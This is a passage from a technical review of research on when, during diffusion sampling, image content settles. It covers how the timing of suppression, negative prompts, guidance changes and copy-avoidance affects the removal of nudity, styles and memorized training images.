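| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.902 | 0.550 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DPM-Solver | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.543 |
| PixArt-alpha, DDIM | 0.935 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.522 |
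| PixArt-alpha, DPM-Solver | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.648 | 0.625 |

Pictures made without any prompt already score above 0.5, so the useful range of scores is narrower than it looks. With the DDIM sampler and the prompt present for the first 40% of the run, Stable Diffusion 1.5 covers 94% of the distance between the no-prompt and full-prompt scores, while PixArt-alpha covers only 46%. Changing the sampler raises PixArt-alpha's figure to 76% but makes little difference for Stable Diffusion.

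Stable Diffusion's text encoder ends every prompt with a marker whose encoding summarises all the words before it. In a similar test, Yi and colleagues swapped these markers between pairs of prompts, and the images tended to match the prompt the marker came from rather than the words in front of it. The swapped marker had almost its full effect even when it was used for only the first few steps.

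This order also appears outside diffusion. *SWITTI* (Voronov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that starts with a single pixel and predicts the picture at higher and higher resolutions. In the paper's examples, switching to a new prompt for the last two resolutions hardly changed what the picture showed, while switching at the middle resolutions blended the subjects of the two prompts.

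Removing a prompt leaves nothing to oppose the content already in the latent. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) test how late a switch to a different prompt can still add a concept to the image. In one case, they start with "a realistic photo of a person" and switch at a chosen step to a prompt for an old person. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then checks whether the finished image shows someone old. Repeating this for every step and many starting noises gives the chance of success at each step. They replace any starting noise that produces an old person without the switch, so that it isn't counted as a success. Once the success rate is low, the absence of the concept is irreversible in the sense used here, with a change of prompt as the intervention.

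The test covered about 800 descriptions and five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had to be introduced early, after which the chance of success fell steeply. Human attributes such as age and gender could be introduced as late as the middle of the run. In the models based on rectified flow, a training method that aims for a straight path from noise to picture, new concepts had to be introduced earlier than in the other diffusion models.

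The deadline for adding a concept also depended on the rest of the scene. Some concepts that could be added to the prompt late in an outdoor setting had to be added early in an indoor one, and an unlikely combination such as a horse in a living room needed an especially early switch. A fixed schedule tuned on one setting may therefore be too late for the same subject in another.

The reverse test, switching from a prompt that includes the concept to one that omits it, is more relevant to unwanted content. Sammani and colleagues tried this too, but found the results less stable and harder to compare across concepts and models, so they relied on insertion. The difficulty is probably that the plainer prompt doesn't contradict the concept. An old person is still a person, so a face that already looks old also fits the prompt "a person" and may not change.

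Image editors, which take a source picture and an instruction, behave similarly. For part of a 50-step run, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, removed the source picture and replaced the instruction with a caption of the intended result. Earlier or longer intervals changed the outcome more, and the effect disappeared as the interval moved towards the end of the run. Steps 11 to 16 worked well on all three editors they tested. On the smallest, the share of edits that followed the instruction correctly rose from 73.4% to 76.5%, while a score for preserving the rest of the picture fell slightly, from 0.805 to 0.781. If they did not restore the source picture after the interval, unrelated parts of the scene could also change.

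### Moving objects from inside the network

A prompt acts on the whole picture at once, so Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) changed the hidden states of Stable Diffusion 1.4 directly to find out when an object's position becomes fixed. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, they used a sparse autoencoder, which is unrelated to the autoencoder that compresses pictures into latents.

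At each location in the picture, a block of the network produces a vector of 1,280 numbers. A single number rarely stands for anything recognisable because the network mixes many features across all of them. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions, here 5,120, and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

vector ≈ constant + z₁ × direction₁ + z₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards a close match to the original vector but allows only 10 or 20 of the weights z to be nonzero. Many of the resulting directions correspond to something a person can name. Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from 40,000 prompts. They labeled a direction "dog", for example, if the places where it was active overlapped enough with the dogs in the finished pictures. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run.

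The layout was already partly readable at the first step, when the model's estimate of the finished picture had no visible content. Each object's final position was predicted from the active directions alone. The overlap between predicted and actual areas was about 0.26 of their combined area, or about 41% of each area if the two are equal in size. Predictions improved until the middle of the run and then levelled off. Predicting the layout this early is possible in principle because DDIM is deterministic.

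Yet the layout could still be changed early in the run. The researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its directions there and weakening them everywhere else. They tested ten kinds of object, including dogs, cars and books. The object ended up in the intended quarter 80% of the time when they intervened at the early stage (the first 40% of the run), 35% at the middle stage (the next 40%) and 23% in the final fifth. Chance would give 25%. Middle-stage interventions sometimes changed what an object was without moving anything. In one picture, strengthening "book" in the top left corner turned a teacup there into a book, while the large book in the scene stayed where it was.

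However, the intervention strength was set to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. These values are not directly comparable because each stage has its own autoencoder. The middle-stage interventions were strong enough to distort the pictures, but the experiment does not rule out that stronger ones could move an object. Information can also bypass the edited block through the network's shortcut connections, which weakens the intervention at every stage.

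Strengthening a direction for "cartoon" at the early stage rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon, whatever the strength. The same kind of change at the middle stage altered the style and left the objects in place, and at the final stage it affected only fine texture. Over 1,000 prompts and three concepts (cartoon, painting, and sea and sand), the picture moved closer to the intended concept in 93% of cases at the middle stage. The figures in the detailed results are 69% for the early stage and 78% for the final one, though these two are swapped in the paper's text. Any increase in similarity to the concept counted as a success, so even an unrelated change might succeed about half the time. The average increase was about three times as large at the middle stage as at either of the others, which is stronger evidence that changes work best there.

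### Why the figures differ

Across these results, a picture's overall arrangement settles before its fine detail, but style's place in that order varies. Sammani and colleagues found that style was among the features a prompt must introduce early. Tinaz and colleagues could change it best in the middle, and Bandara and colleagues found that the prompt's signal for artistic styles entered later than its signal for objects. These tests counted different kinds of change as style. Turning a photograph into a sketch changes large areas of the picture, and Sammani and colleagues counted a switch as successful only if the vision-language model recognised the new style. Tinaz and colleagues' measure required only a slightly flatter, more cartoon-like surface. Imitating a painter could involve both kinds of change, so there may be no single deadline for changing it.

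The findings on colour conflict less than they seem to. In Li and Chen's pictures, colour settled after background and size, but all three settled so early that colour would still count as early compared with age or gender.

Timing also depends on the sampler, because samplers do not remove the same amount of noise at every step. *Semantic Detour Flow* reports that its model largely settles the class of a picture within the first 7% of the path from noise to image. The sampler takes small steps near the noise and larger ones later, covering f⁴ of the path after a fraction f of the steps, so it reaches 7% of the path about halfway through the steps (f = 0.51). An operator who acted after 10% of the steps would therefore be early enough, while one who waited for 10% of the path would probably be too late. In this model, the difference between the predictions with and without the class label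 also shrinks five- to tenfold after 5% of the path, so using guidance to strengthen the label from then on has little effect.

### Generators with very few steps

Many fast generators are trained to imitate a slower model in about four steps. Yu and Lu's bends all occur in the first quarter of the run. If the fast generators' layouts settled at the same fractions of the run, they would settle before the end of step 1.

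Park, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, measured how video models respond when a user changes the prompt while the video is running. The models generate video in chunks of about three quarters of a second, with four denoising steps per chunk. At each step, the researchers kept the noisy chunk fixed, estimated the finished chunk under the old and the new prompt, and divided the difference between the estimates by the size of the previous chunk. In the model Self Forcing, with earlier frames hidden, this response was 0.62 at step 1, 0.19 at step 2 and 0.03 at step 4. In a second model, LongLive, it was 0.60 at step 1, 0.23 at step 2 and about a thirteenth of its initial value at step 4. Park and colleagues suggest that the first step matters so much because it covers most of the noise range.

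Earlier frames reduce the response further. Normally the model can draw on the chunks it has already produced, which keeps the video continuous. With those chunks visible, the response at step 1 dropped to 0.10 in Self Forcing and 0.16 in LongLive. In 100 attempts to change the prompt halfway through a ten-second video, the new content appeared in 20% of cases with Self Forcing and 36% with LongLive. Hiding all earlier frames while the model generated the first chunk after the change raised these rates to 75% and 78%, but the subject and background no longer matched the rest of the video.

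These results leave little opportunity to inspect a four-step generation and correct it partway. The first estimate of the picture is available only after the network has run once, and by the next step the response to a new prompt has fallen to about a third of its initial value. An operator can still change the prompt beforehand, apply a correction at step 1 before seeing any of the picture, or check the finished image and discard it if necessary. Discarding it wastes less computation than with a 50-step model.

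Video can also be corrected early, because each chunk has its own first step and the previous chunk is already visible. Park and colleagues use this to make the video follow a changed prompt. They add noise to the previous chunk, denoise it once under the new prompt with the earlier frames hidden, and add the resulting difference to the model's estimates for the next chunk, at full strength in step 1 and half strength in step 2. Across seven models, the average success rate for changing a single attribute rose from 21% to 58%. The correction is available in step 1 because it comes from the previous chunk, which a generator that makes a single still image doesn't have.

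## Suppressing an unwanted concept in only some denoising steps

A generator with 30 or 50 steps leaves much more time for a correction than one with four. The longer run also lets researchers test timing directly, by applying the same safety measure during different parts of the run and counting the unwanted images that still appear. In most of these tests, the first third of the run matters most for removing a concept, but the results conflict on whether a defence should cover the very first steps.

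### How suppression works

Most image generators bring in the text through cross-attention. Each token of the prompt supplies two vectors, a key and a value. At every step, the network compares the features at each location in the picture with the keys. This gives each token a weight, and the network adds the weighted sum of the values to the features at that location:

text signal = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

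The keys therefore mainly determine where a word takes effect, and the values determine what it contributes. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with FLUX, whose attention layers process text and image together. Swapping the values between a cat prompt and a dog prompt changed the animal in the picture, while swapping the keys changed little.

Bandara and colleagues suppress concepts with spectral nullification, a method that Bae and colleagues introduced in 2026. It edits the matrices that turn a token's encoding into its contribution to the picture. Any such matrix can be rewritten as a sum of simple components:

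matrix = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component multiplies the amount of direction u in a token's encoding by σ and adds that much of direction v to the image features. To find the components that carry nudity, the method compares the encodings of prompts that differ only in whether they mention nudity. The 20% of components that respond most strongly to the difference form the concept's signature, and suppression sets them to zero. The model needs no retraining, so an operator can switch suppression on or off at any step.

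### One window at a time

Bandara and colleagues tested suppression in four separate windows of steps, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30 denoising steps. They took prompts from P4D, an automated method for finding prompts that get past defences, and counted the nude images with an automatic detector. They also used the CLIP score to measure how well images generated from 1,000 harmless captions still matched their text.

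| Steps with suppression | Attack success rate | Reduction in points | Reduction per step | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | – | – | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.85% | 31.91 | 6.4 | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.64% | 12.12 | 2.4 | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.18% | 6.58 | 0.7 | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.43% | 2.33 | 0.2 | 31.12 |
| All | 18.54% | 51.22 | 1.7 | 30.64 |

Suppressing nudity for one step in the first window reduces attack success about 27 times as much as doing so for one step in the last. But there is no sharp cut-off. Suppression in the first five steps alone achieves 62% of the reduction from suppressing throughout, so later steps also matter, which fits a steep but continuous decline. The reductions from suppressing in each of the four windows separately add up to 52.94 points, close to the 51.22 points from suppressing throughout. The figures have no margins of error,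 and the reduction in the last window is small enough to be chance.

Suppressing the concept in later steps still helps after early suppression. If each window prevented the same share of nude images regardless of what happened in the others, suppression in all four would leave an attack success rate of about 27%, but Bandara and colleagues measured 18.54%. Later suppression probably still helps because the model uses the prompt at every step. If suppression stops after step 5, the remaining steps can still add some of what the first five left out.

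Early suppression is also preferable because it lowered the CLIP score for the harmless captions less. The score fell by 0.07 with suppression in steps 0 to 5 and by 0.42 with suppression in steps 20 to 30. The late window is twice as long, but the drop per step was still about three times as large.

### Concept energy and the proportional schedule

To explain this pattern, Bandara and colleagues measure how strongly a concept is present in the text signal at each step. They record the signal with and without the concept in the prompt, average the difference over the whole picture, and calculate how much of it lies along each component's output direction v. If d₁, d₂ and so on are these amounts, averaged over six pairs of prompts, then

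concept energy = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

They calculated the energy of 36 concepts, twelve in each of three categories. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 90% of the energy had entered by about step 14 for harmful content, step 18 for objects and step 22 for styles. The halfway points came in the same order. The larger model SDXL also showed this order.

The standard errors of the category averages imply that a single concept's halfway point is typically about three steps from its category's average, while neighbouring categories are only about two steps apart. A schedule based on the category alone could therefore be several steps off for a particular concept. Nudity, for example, reaches its halfway point later than its category's average. The four windows in the table contain 43%, 23%, 22% and 12% of its energy, which puts the halfway point between steps 6 and 7, close to the average for objects.

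Bandara and colleagues use the energy to derive how strong the suppression should be at each step. Let s be its strength, from 0 to 1, c the part of the signal that carries the concept, and h the harmless part that the suppression also removes. They minimise the total damage, the sum of s²h² over all steps, while requiring the total removal, the sum of sc, to reach a fixed amount. At the best solution, a little more removal must cost the same at every step, which gives

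s = λc / (2h²)

where λ is a constant that sets the overall strength. If h² is the same at every step, s is proportional to c, and they use the concept energy as an estimate of c.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two steps, with c equal to 4 at the first and 1 at the second, and h equal to 1 at both. Uniform suppression at 0.6 removes 3 units of the concept with a penalty of 0.72. Proportional suppression, at about 0.71 and 0.18, removes the same 3 units with a penalty of 0.53.

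The assumption about h² seems reasonable, since its standard deviation across steps was 9.4% of its mean, compared with 67.1% for concept energy. But the derivation also assumes that removing a unit of the concept is equally useful at every step, because it adds up the amounts removed without weighting them. The window test contradicts this, as attack success fell by 0.74 points for every 1% of the energy suppressed in the first window and by 0.19 points in the last. Early energy seems to matter more than its size indicates, so the best removal schedule may favour the first steps even more than the proportional rule does.

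The proportional schedule worked better than uniform suppression. With the same components, it lowered attack success from 18.54% to 12.76% and raised the CLIP score for harmless captions from 30.64 to 31.25. When Bandara and colleagues also suppressed only the components active at each step, attack success fell to 10.93% and the CLIP score rose to 31.37.

The theory predicts the improvement in quality but not the drop in nude images. The proportional schedule suppresses the concept less than the uniform one at most steps and never suppresses it more, so by the theory's measure it should remove less. In another comparison, Bandara and colleagues gave both methods about the same total amount of suppression, and 43.27% of attacks then succeeded against the uniform version. But they matched the totals by cutting the uniform version's signature from 20% of the components to 8%. The comparison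 therefore changes which components are suppressed as well as when, and can't show how much of the gain comes from timing.

### Stopping after six steps

*Uni-AdaVD* describes a method that works on the value vectors. It builds a target vector for the unwanted concept and subtracts the part of each value that points in the same direction:

new value = value − δ × (value · target) / (target · target) × target

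The dots stand for the dot product. Setting δ to 1 removes everything in the target direction. The method makes δ larger for tokens that resemble the target and smaller for others, to interfere less with the rest of the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues tested when erasure has to happen in FLUX, using 30 denoising steps and the cartoon dog Snoopy as the unwanted concept. Erasing Snoopy in steps 1 to 6 was enough, whether or not the erasure continued. Starting after step 6 did not reliably remove him. This cutoff is sharper than the decline in the window test, but the evidence is weaker because it consists of example pictures of one character, with no success rates.

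They still chose steps 1 to 6 for their method. Its results on harder prompts suggest that six steps are not always enough. With their method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 37.17% of P4D attacks still produced nudity. This is close to the 37.85% that remained when Bandara and colleagues suppressed nudity in only the first five steps, although the two tests used different suppression methods and may not have used the same prompts.

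### Negative prompts take effect late

An older and simpler defence is the negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. It replaces the empty prompt in guidance, so the sampler subtracts the prediction made with it. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied its timing in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps and found that it acts with a delay. The network's attention for the word "glasses" was on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until step 8 when it was in the negative prompt. Over ten pairs of prompts, attention to nouns in the negative prompt, relative to the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, peaked near step 5. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off near step 10.

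The delay occurs because the network makes the two guidance predictions separately, and they affect each other only through the latent they share. A negative prompt can therefore cancel an object only after the ordinary prompt has begun to form it in the latent.

For the same reason, a negative prompt can backfire if it is active only at the beginning. In one of Ban and colleagues' examples, using "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps produced glasses in a portrait that would otherwise have had none. They explain that subtracting an object's shape from an empty background also leaves a shape, which the model completes once the negative prompt is gone. In support, they show that a negative prompt increases the object's presence in the ordinary prediction, and that consecutive noise predictions point in almost the same direction. The second finding is weak evidence because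 the latent changes little between steps whatever the prompt. The paper shows this effect in a few pictures and does not measure how often it happens.

They also measured how the starting step affects the number of consecutive steps a negative prompt needs to remove an object. For one pair of prompts, removal took about ten steps when the negative prompt started at step 1, but only about four when it started at step 6. Both removals finished around step 9 or 10, so the negative prompt had achieved almost nothing in the first five steps. After step 11, it no longer removed the object.

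Ban and colleagues compared using the negative prompt only in steps 5 to 15 with using it throughout. They tested 1,000 captions from each of six collections, with five starting noises per caption. According to GPT-4V, a model that can examine pictures, the negative prompt removed the object in 63.5% of cases when used throughout and in 54.2% when limited to the middle steps. (The paper's caption reverses these figures, but its text and calculated ratios fit only this reading.) Limiting the prompt to the middle steps kept more of the original picture in 82.8% of the comparisons.

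These results are consistent with the window test. Spectral nullification weakens the concept in the text signal from the first step, before anything has appeared in the picture. A negative prompt leaves that signal in place and is meant to cancel its effect. The best step to start at therefore depends on the type of intervention as well as on the model and the concept.

### Reversing guidance once the layout has formed

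*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the first denoising steps unchanged. Ordinary guidance moves the latent towards whatever the prompt adds, and the method reverses that direction only in the later steps. In the paper's examples with 50 steps, reversing after about 15 steps changed one attribute, such as turning a doctor into a model or a man into a woman, and kept the picture natural. Reversing after about five steps destroyed the picture's structure, and reversing after about 25 changed only fine details.

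Their method, ANT, builds this behaviour into the model's weights. It trains the model to keep its predictions for the unwanted concept close to the original model's until a chosen denoising step, and to turn them away from the concept after that. The paper describes the second phase as mid-to-late, but the switch comes after only about 7 of 50 steps for nudity, 10 for celebrities and 3 for artistic styles. Seven steps out of 50 correspond to about four out of 30, so for nudity ANT takes effect before the end of Bandara and colleagues' first window. The two approaches differ over a few steps at the beginning, not over which half of the run to act in.

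Reversed guidance is also stronger than suppression, because it pushes the picture away from the concept instead of just withholding it. It may therefore still work when started somewhat later. On 4,703 test prompts, applying ANT to Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the number of exposed body parts in the pictures from 743 to 23. ANT did less well on prompts designed to get past defences. In Bandara and colleagues' comparison, 32.46% of P4D attacks succeeded against it, more than against uniform spectral nullification.

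In an experiment on erasing 100 celebrities, restricting erasure to the steps after the switch preserved other celebrities slightly better but removed the targets slightly less well. When training turned predictions away from the targets at all steps, a face detector still recognised them in 1.9% of their portraits, and it recognised 77.9% of portraits of 100 other celebrities whom the model was meant to keep. When training applied the same term only after the switch, the figures were 3.1% and 80.9%. Most of the improvement in preservation came from the terms that hold other predictions in place, which raised recognition of the other celebrities to 88.1% but also raised recognition of the erased ones to 4.3%.

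Training a diffusion model to suppress a concept in only some denoising steps does not cleanly isolate the effect of timing, because the model uses the same weights at every step. Li and colleagues found that training on the later steps alone also altered the early predictions.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DuMo*, leave the original weights unchanged and add a separate erasing module, which they can switch on for part of the run. Erasing Van Gogh's style in only the first quarter mainly changed the structure of the picture, while erasing it in the second and third quarters mainly changed style and detail. They then used training to set the strength for each part of the run, balancing erasure against preservation, and the second quarter received the highest average strength. This result is for one painter's style, and the same procedure might favour an earlier stage for a subject that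 depends on the structure of the picture.

### Checking the picture before correcting it

All of these methods follow a schedule fixed in advance. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the image partway through generation. It decodes the model's estimate of the finished image and uses a vision-language model to check for the unwanted concept. If the concept is present, the remaining steps use a different text signal in the affected parts of the image; otherwise, generation continues unchanged. The new signal is based on a replacement description, which for nudity describes a person covered in clothing.

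They tested a single check at different points in a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 2.1, with two pictures for each of 100 prompts. Ranges in the table cover two versions of the correction, one limited to the affected area and one applied to the whole picture.

| Steps completed before the check | Pictures with nudity | Share of cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 61.5% | – |
| 0 | 58.0% | 6% |
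| 10 | 12.0–13.5% | about 80% |
| 20 | 22.0–22.5% | about 64% |
| 30 | 40.0% | 35% |
| 40 | 52.5–53.5% | about 14% |

At the start of the run, the check fails because the estimate shows too little. From the middle onwards, it detects the content almost every time, so failures at that stage happen because the correction doesn't work. In many pictures, nudity is detectable by then, but this intervention can no longer remove it.

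How late an intervention can start and still work also depends on its strength. Spectral nullification during the last third of the run prevented only about 3% of nude images, while replacement during the last 40% prevented 35%. The experiments used different models and prompts, but the gap is large, and it makes sense that adding clothes works better at this stage than only removing the concept from the text signal.

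A negative prompt reduced nudity to 18.5% when used from the start, but it was much less effective as a late correction. When Meng and colleagues applied it only after a check had found nudity, with checks after 10 and 30 steps, 48.5% of the pictures still contained nudity. Missed detections were not the main problem, because the replacement method reduced nudity to about 12% with a single check after 10 steps. Ban and colleagues had found that a similar starting point, step 6 of 30, worked well for removing objects, but a nude body may cover most of the picture, unlike an object such as a pair of glasses.

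Checking after both 10 and 30 steps worked better than checking once. It reduced the share of pictures containing nudity to 4.0%, because the second check could catch pictures that the first had missed or failed to correct. The vision-language model roughly tripled the time per picture, from 2.81 to 8.48 seconds. With small specialised detectors instead, each picture took 4.26 seconds and 4.5% contained nudity. The same kind of detector could also stop the generation, but correcting it still gives the user a picture.

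### Removal against preservation

When suppression starts later, more of the unwanted concept is already in the picture, but an earlier start can change more of everything else. In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by varying the starting point for several concepts. Earlier starts removed the target more thoroughly but did more damage to related concepts and general image quality, while later starts risked leaving the target in place. They therefore choose a separate starting point for each concept.

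This seems to conflict with the window test, in which early suppression did the least harm, because the two measured harm differently. The window test checked whether pictures still matched their harmless captions, and a picture can match its caption equally well with a completely different layout. Ban and colleagues measured how closely a picture resembled the one the model would have made without the intervention, and early changes are the most likely to reduce that resemblance. A user who wants a portrait without glasses will care about this. An operator who wants to block nudity has little reason to preserve the original composition, and more reason to care about failures on hostile prompts and side effects on harmless ones.

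Making the intervention depend on whether the concept is present can reduce side effects on harmless prompts without delaying the intervention. Gong and colleagues add small correction modules to the network and measure, at each layer, what share of the current features lies in the directions associated with the concept. Features unrelated to the concept would still have a share of about √(K/C) by chance, where K is the number of those directions and C is the number of feature dimensions. The correction becomes strong only when the measured share exceeds this level by 0.03.

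None of the test pictures contained nudity, with or without this gate. On harmless captions, the gate brought the pictures closer to the original model's, reducing FID (a measure of how much two sets of images differ) from 27.50 to 19.27. Much of the ungated version's damage therefore came from correcting pictures, or stages of a picture, in which the concept was hardly present.

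## Copied training images and the point of no return

Copied training images are the best case for distinguishing irreversible content from content that survived only because the correction was weak, since a program can measure how close a generated image is to a known original. Jaziri and colleagues define irreversibility for these copies and test how late in a generation a copy can still be prevented.

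### The definition of a memorization basin

A noisy picture is in the memorization basin if generation still ends in a copy under every sequence of disturbances, each of length at most δ. This condition is much stricter than being settled, because it covers disturbances chosen by someone who knows the network and wants to avoid the copy.

The basin also depends on the sampler and its schedule. The main experiments used DDIM with 99 steps. Because δ limits each step separately, a schedule with more steps allows more total disturbance. The basin shrinks as δ grows, so a generation can be past the point of no return for small disturbances but not for larger ones.

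Finally, the definition needs a rule for what counts as a copy. Jaziri and colleagues call an image a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This works if the training pictures are all distinct, but if the collection contained the same picture twice, the two distances would be almost equal and even a perfect copy would fail.

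### Looking for the moment of entry

Since a full test is impossible, Jaziri and colleagues looked for a measurable sign of basin entry. They trained a model without prompts on 4,096 small greyscale portraits and examined how its noise prediction responds to slight changes in the noisy picture. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes this response. Its singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on in decreasing order, measure how strong the response is in different directions.

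Early in the run, the response is about equally strong in all directions. Later, one direction becomes dominant, which they measure as

relative gap = (σ₁ − σ₂) / σ₁

On paths that end in a copy, the gap opens more sharply and the other directions then catch up. The theory explains why they catch up. Once only one training picture fits the noisy one, the ideal prediction is

predicted noise = (noisy picture − √a × training picture) / √(1 − a)

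Any small change to the noisy picture then changes the prediction by the same factor, 1/√(1 − a), whatever its direction.

They take the point just before the gap rises most steeply as the likely time of entry. Paths that end in new pictures also have such a point, so finding one does not show that a picture is a copy. Finding the steepest rise also requires the whole run, so the point can be located only after the run ends.

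To test the marker, the researchers took 5,000 generations that had ended in copies and searched for disturbances that would have prevented them. One test limited the disturbances to an average of 0.003 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is less than one grey level in an ordinary digital image. The search prevented 96% of the copies when it began ten steps before the marker, 54% when it began at the marker and 7% when it began ten steps after it. Larger disturbances worked until later in the run. Random disturbances of the same size almost never prevented a copy.

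Each escape proves that a picture was outside the basin, so for this δ, at least 54% of these generations had not entered it at the marker. The other 46% may have entered it, or the search may have missed a way out. Two different search methods agreed in more than 97% of cases, which makes frequent misses less likely but doesn't rule them out. Part of the decline comes from the limit itself, since a later start leaves fewer steps for disturbing the picture. Jaziri and colleagues therefore treat the marker as a sign that escape is becoming harder, not as proof that the picture has entered the basin.

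### Steering away from a copy

Jaziri and colleagues also used the dominant direction to reduce copying. At each step, they reversed the part of the model's update that lay along this direction and left the rest unchanged. This typically turned the update by only about four degrees. Doing this from step 60 onwards reduced the share of copies from 51.6% to 7.6% in a heavily overtrained model, while turning the update by the same angle in a random direction left it at 50.8%. Most copies could therefore still be avoided after 60% of the run, but only if the update was turned in the right direction.

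In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a similar correction was applied during the first 18 of 50 steps for 500 captions known to produce copies. The share of images above a common threshold for copying fell from 30.3% to 9.6%. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the direction itself, because guidance was also 30% weaker and there was no random control. The correction also lowered the score for how well images matched their text by 0.017, both for the memorized captions and for 100 captions that did not produce copies.

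### Delaying guidance

Weaker guidance could matter because guidance itself may cause copying. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024). They generated images from memorized captions without guidance at first, then switched it on at different steps. In one 50-step example, switching it on after about 22% of the run still produced the training picture, but waiting one more step, until about 24%, produced a new image that matched the caption.

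Jain and colleagues set g, the strength of guidance, to zero during the delay, which removes the prompt as well as its amplification. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt's influence in the early steps led to the copy, but not whether the same prompt would have done so without amplification.

For memorized captions, the difference between the two predictions is unusually large at the start. Without guidance, it drops steeply at about the step after which turning guidance on no longer produces the copy. If guidance is on from the beginning, the difference stays large throughout. The method tracks this difference and switches guidance on after its first local minimum. This requires no extra predictions, since the sampler already computes both. The right moment to switch varied with the caption and the starting noise. In two examples from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it came after about 20%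 and 35% of the run, while a model fine-tuned on 10,000 images had a fixed switching point halfway through.

They also tried reversing guidance during the delay to push the image away from the copy sooner. The table gives the 95th percentile of similarity to training images, so 5% of generated images were at least this similar. Scores above 0.5 suggest copying.

| Model | Guidance throughout | Delayed guidance | Reversed, then normal |
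|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on 10,000 images | 0.650 | 0.286 | 0.381 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned with 200 heavily repeated captions | 0.798 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 500 memorized captions | 0.926 | 0.872 | 0.868 |

Delayed guidance worked well in the first model but left many near-copies in the last, the only one of the three not fine-tuned for the experiment. In that model, it reduced the average similarity from 0.551 to 0.300, so it helped with most images but failed on the hardest ones. Reversing guidance made the worst cases worse in both fine-tuned models.

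The method also requires identifying memorized captions in advance, because other captions have no such switching point. Jain and colleagues suggest doing this by measuring the size of the difference between the two predictions at the first step. Jaziri and colleagues tested a detector based on this difference and found an AUROC of 0.985, which fell to 0.668 when the text encoder ignored the filler tokens after each caption. The test captions were also easy to tell apart without an image model, since a classifier that used only short sequences of their characters reached 0.986. Detection may therefore be less reliable on captions from other sources.

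### Two meanings of "basin"

Jain and colleagues' attraction basin contains the states from which a generation will very probably end near the training picture if guidance stays on for all remaining steps. In this report's terms, the copy is settled under guidance in those states. For a fully memorized caption, even the starting noise is in the basin. A generation can leave the basin by continuing for a while without guidance, and the proposed remedy depends on this.

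By definition, Jaziri and colleagues' memorization basin has no such exit. Switching guidance off disturbs the sampler's step. If δ is large enough to allow this disturbance, all the states from which Jain and colleagues' method avoids a copy lie outside the memorization basin. If δ is smaller, some of those states may lie inside, and from those the method works by making a larger change than the definition permits. The two results are therefore compatible, but the statement that a generation "has entered the basin" is unclear unless it specifies which basin.

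### Repeated noising and denoising

Both definitions concern a single run. Another way to test a copy's stability is to repeatedly add noise to the finished picture and denoise it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) introduced this procedure to extract training pictures, but the procedure also shows how long a copy can persist. In one sequence from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the pictures kept showing the same furnished room for over 2,000 cycles, then changed to a different room. The sequence later left the second room and returned to it. Someone who stopped after 1,000 cycles could have concluded that the first room was permanent.

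In each picture, the layout of the room came back in every cycle, but details such as the artwork on the wall kept changing. Whether the picture was "fixed" therefore depends on whether the layout alone counts as a copy.

In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) followed individual paths in the same model for 200 cycles. One path reached a training picture only after 70 cycles, from a first image that looked nothing like it. Two others had the same prompt and the same amount of noise per cycle and differed only in their random numbers. One of them reached a training picture early, left it at around cycle 100 and came back, while the other did not reach one until cycle 50. A path could therefore produce a copy even if its first fifty images contained none, and it could leave a copy after reaching it.

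Their theorem explains why copies can last so long without being permanent. It assumes an ideal model that has memorized its training set exactly. Starting from one training picture, the chance that a cycle ends at a different one is at most

½ × the sum of exp(−d² / 8q) over all other training pictures

where d is the distance to the other picture and q is the variance of the added noise relative to the signal. Isolated pictures and weak noise make this chance tiny. But it is never zero, so in the ideal model every path eventually leaves. If h is the chance of returning to the same picture in one cycle, the chance of doing so in each of M cycles is h^M. With h at 0.999, a path has a 61% chance of staying for 500 cycles, but only a 0.7% chance of staying for 5,000.

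Verma and colleagues checked this rule on eight-dimensional artificial data. At one noise level, it predicted that 66.0% of paths would stay for 500 cycles, and 66.5% did. When each cycle went back twice as far through the noise schedule, it predicted 9.6%, and 9.7% stayed. In a model trained on small portraits, paths likewise stayed with one training picture under weaker noise but jumped to another stable picture under stronger noise.

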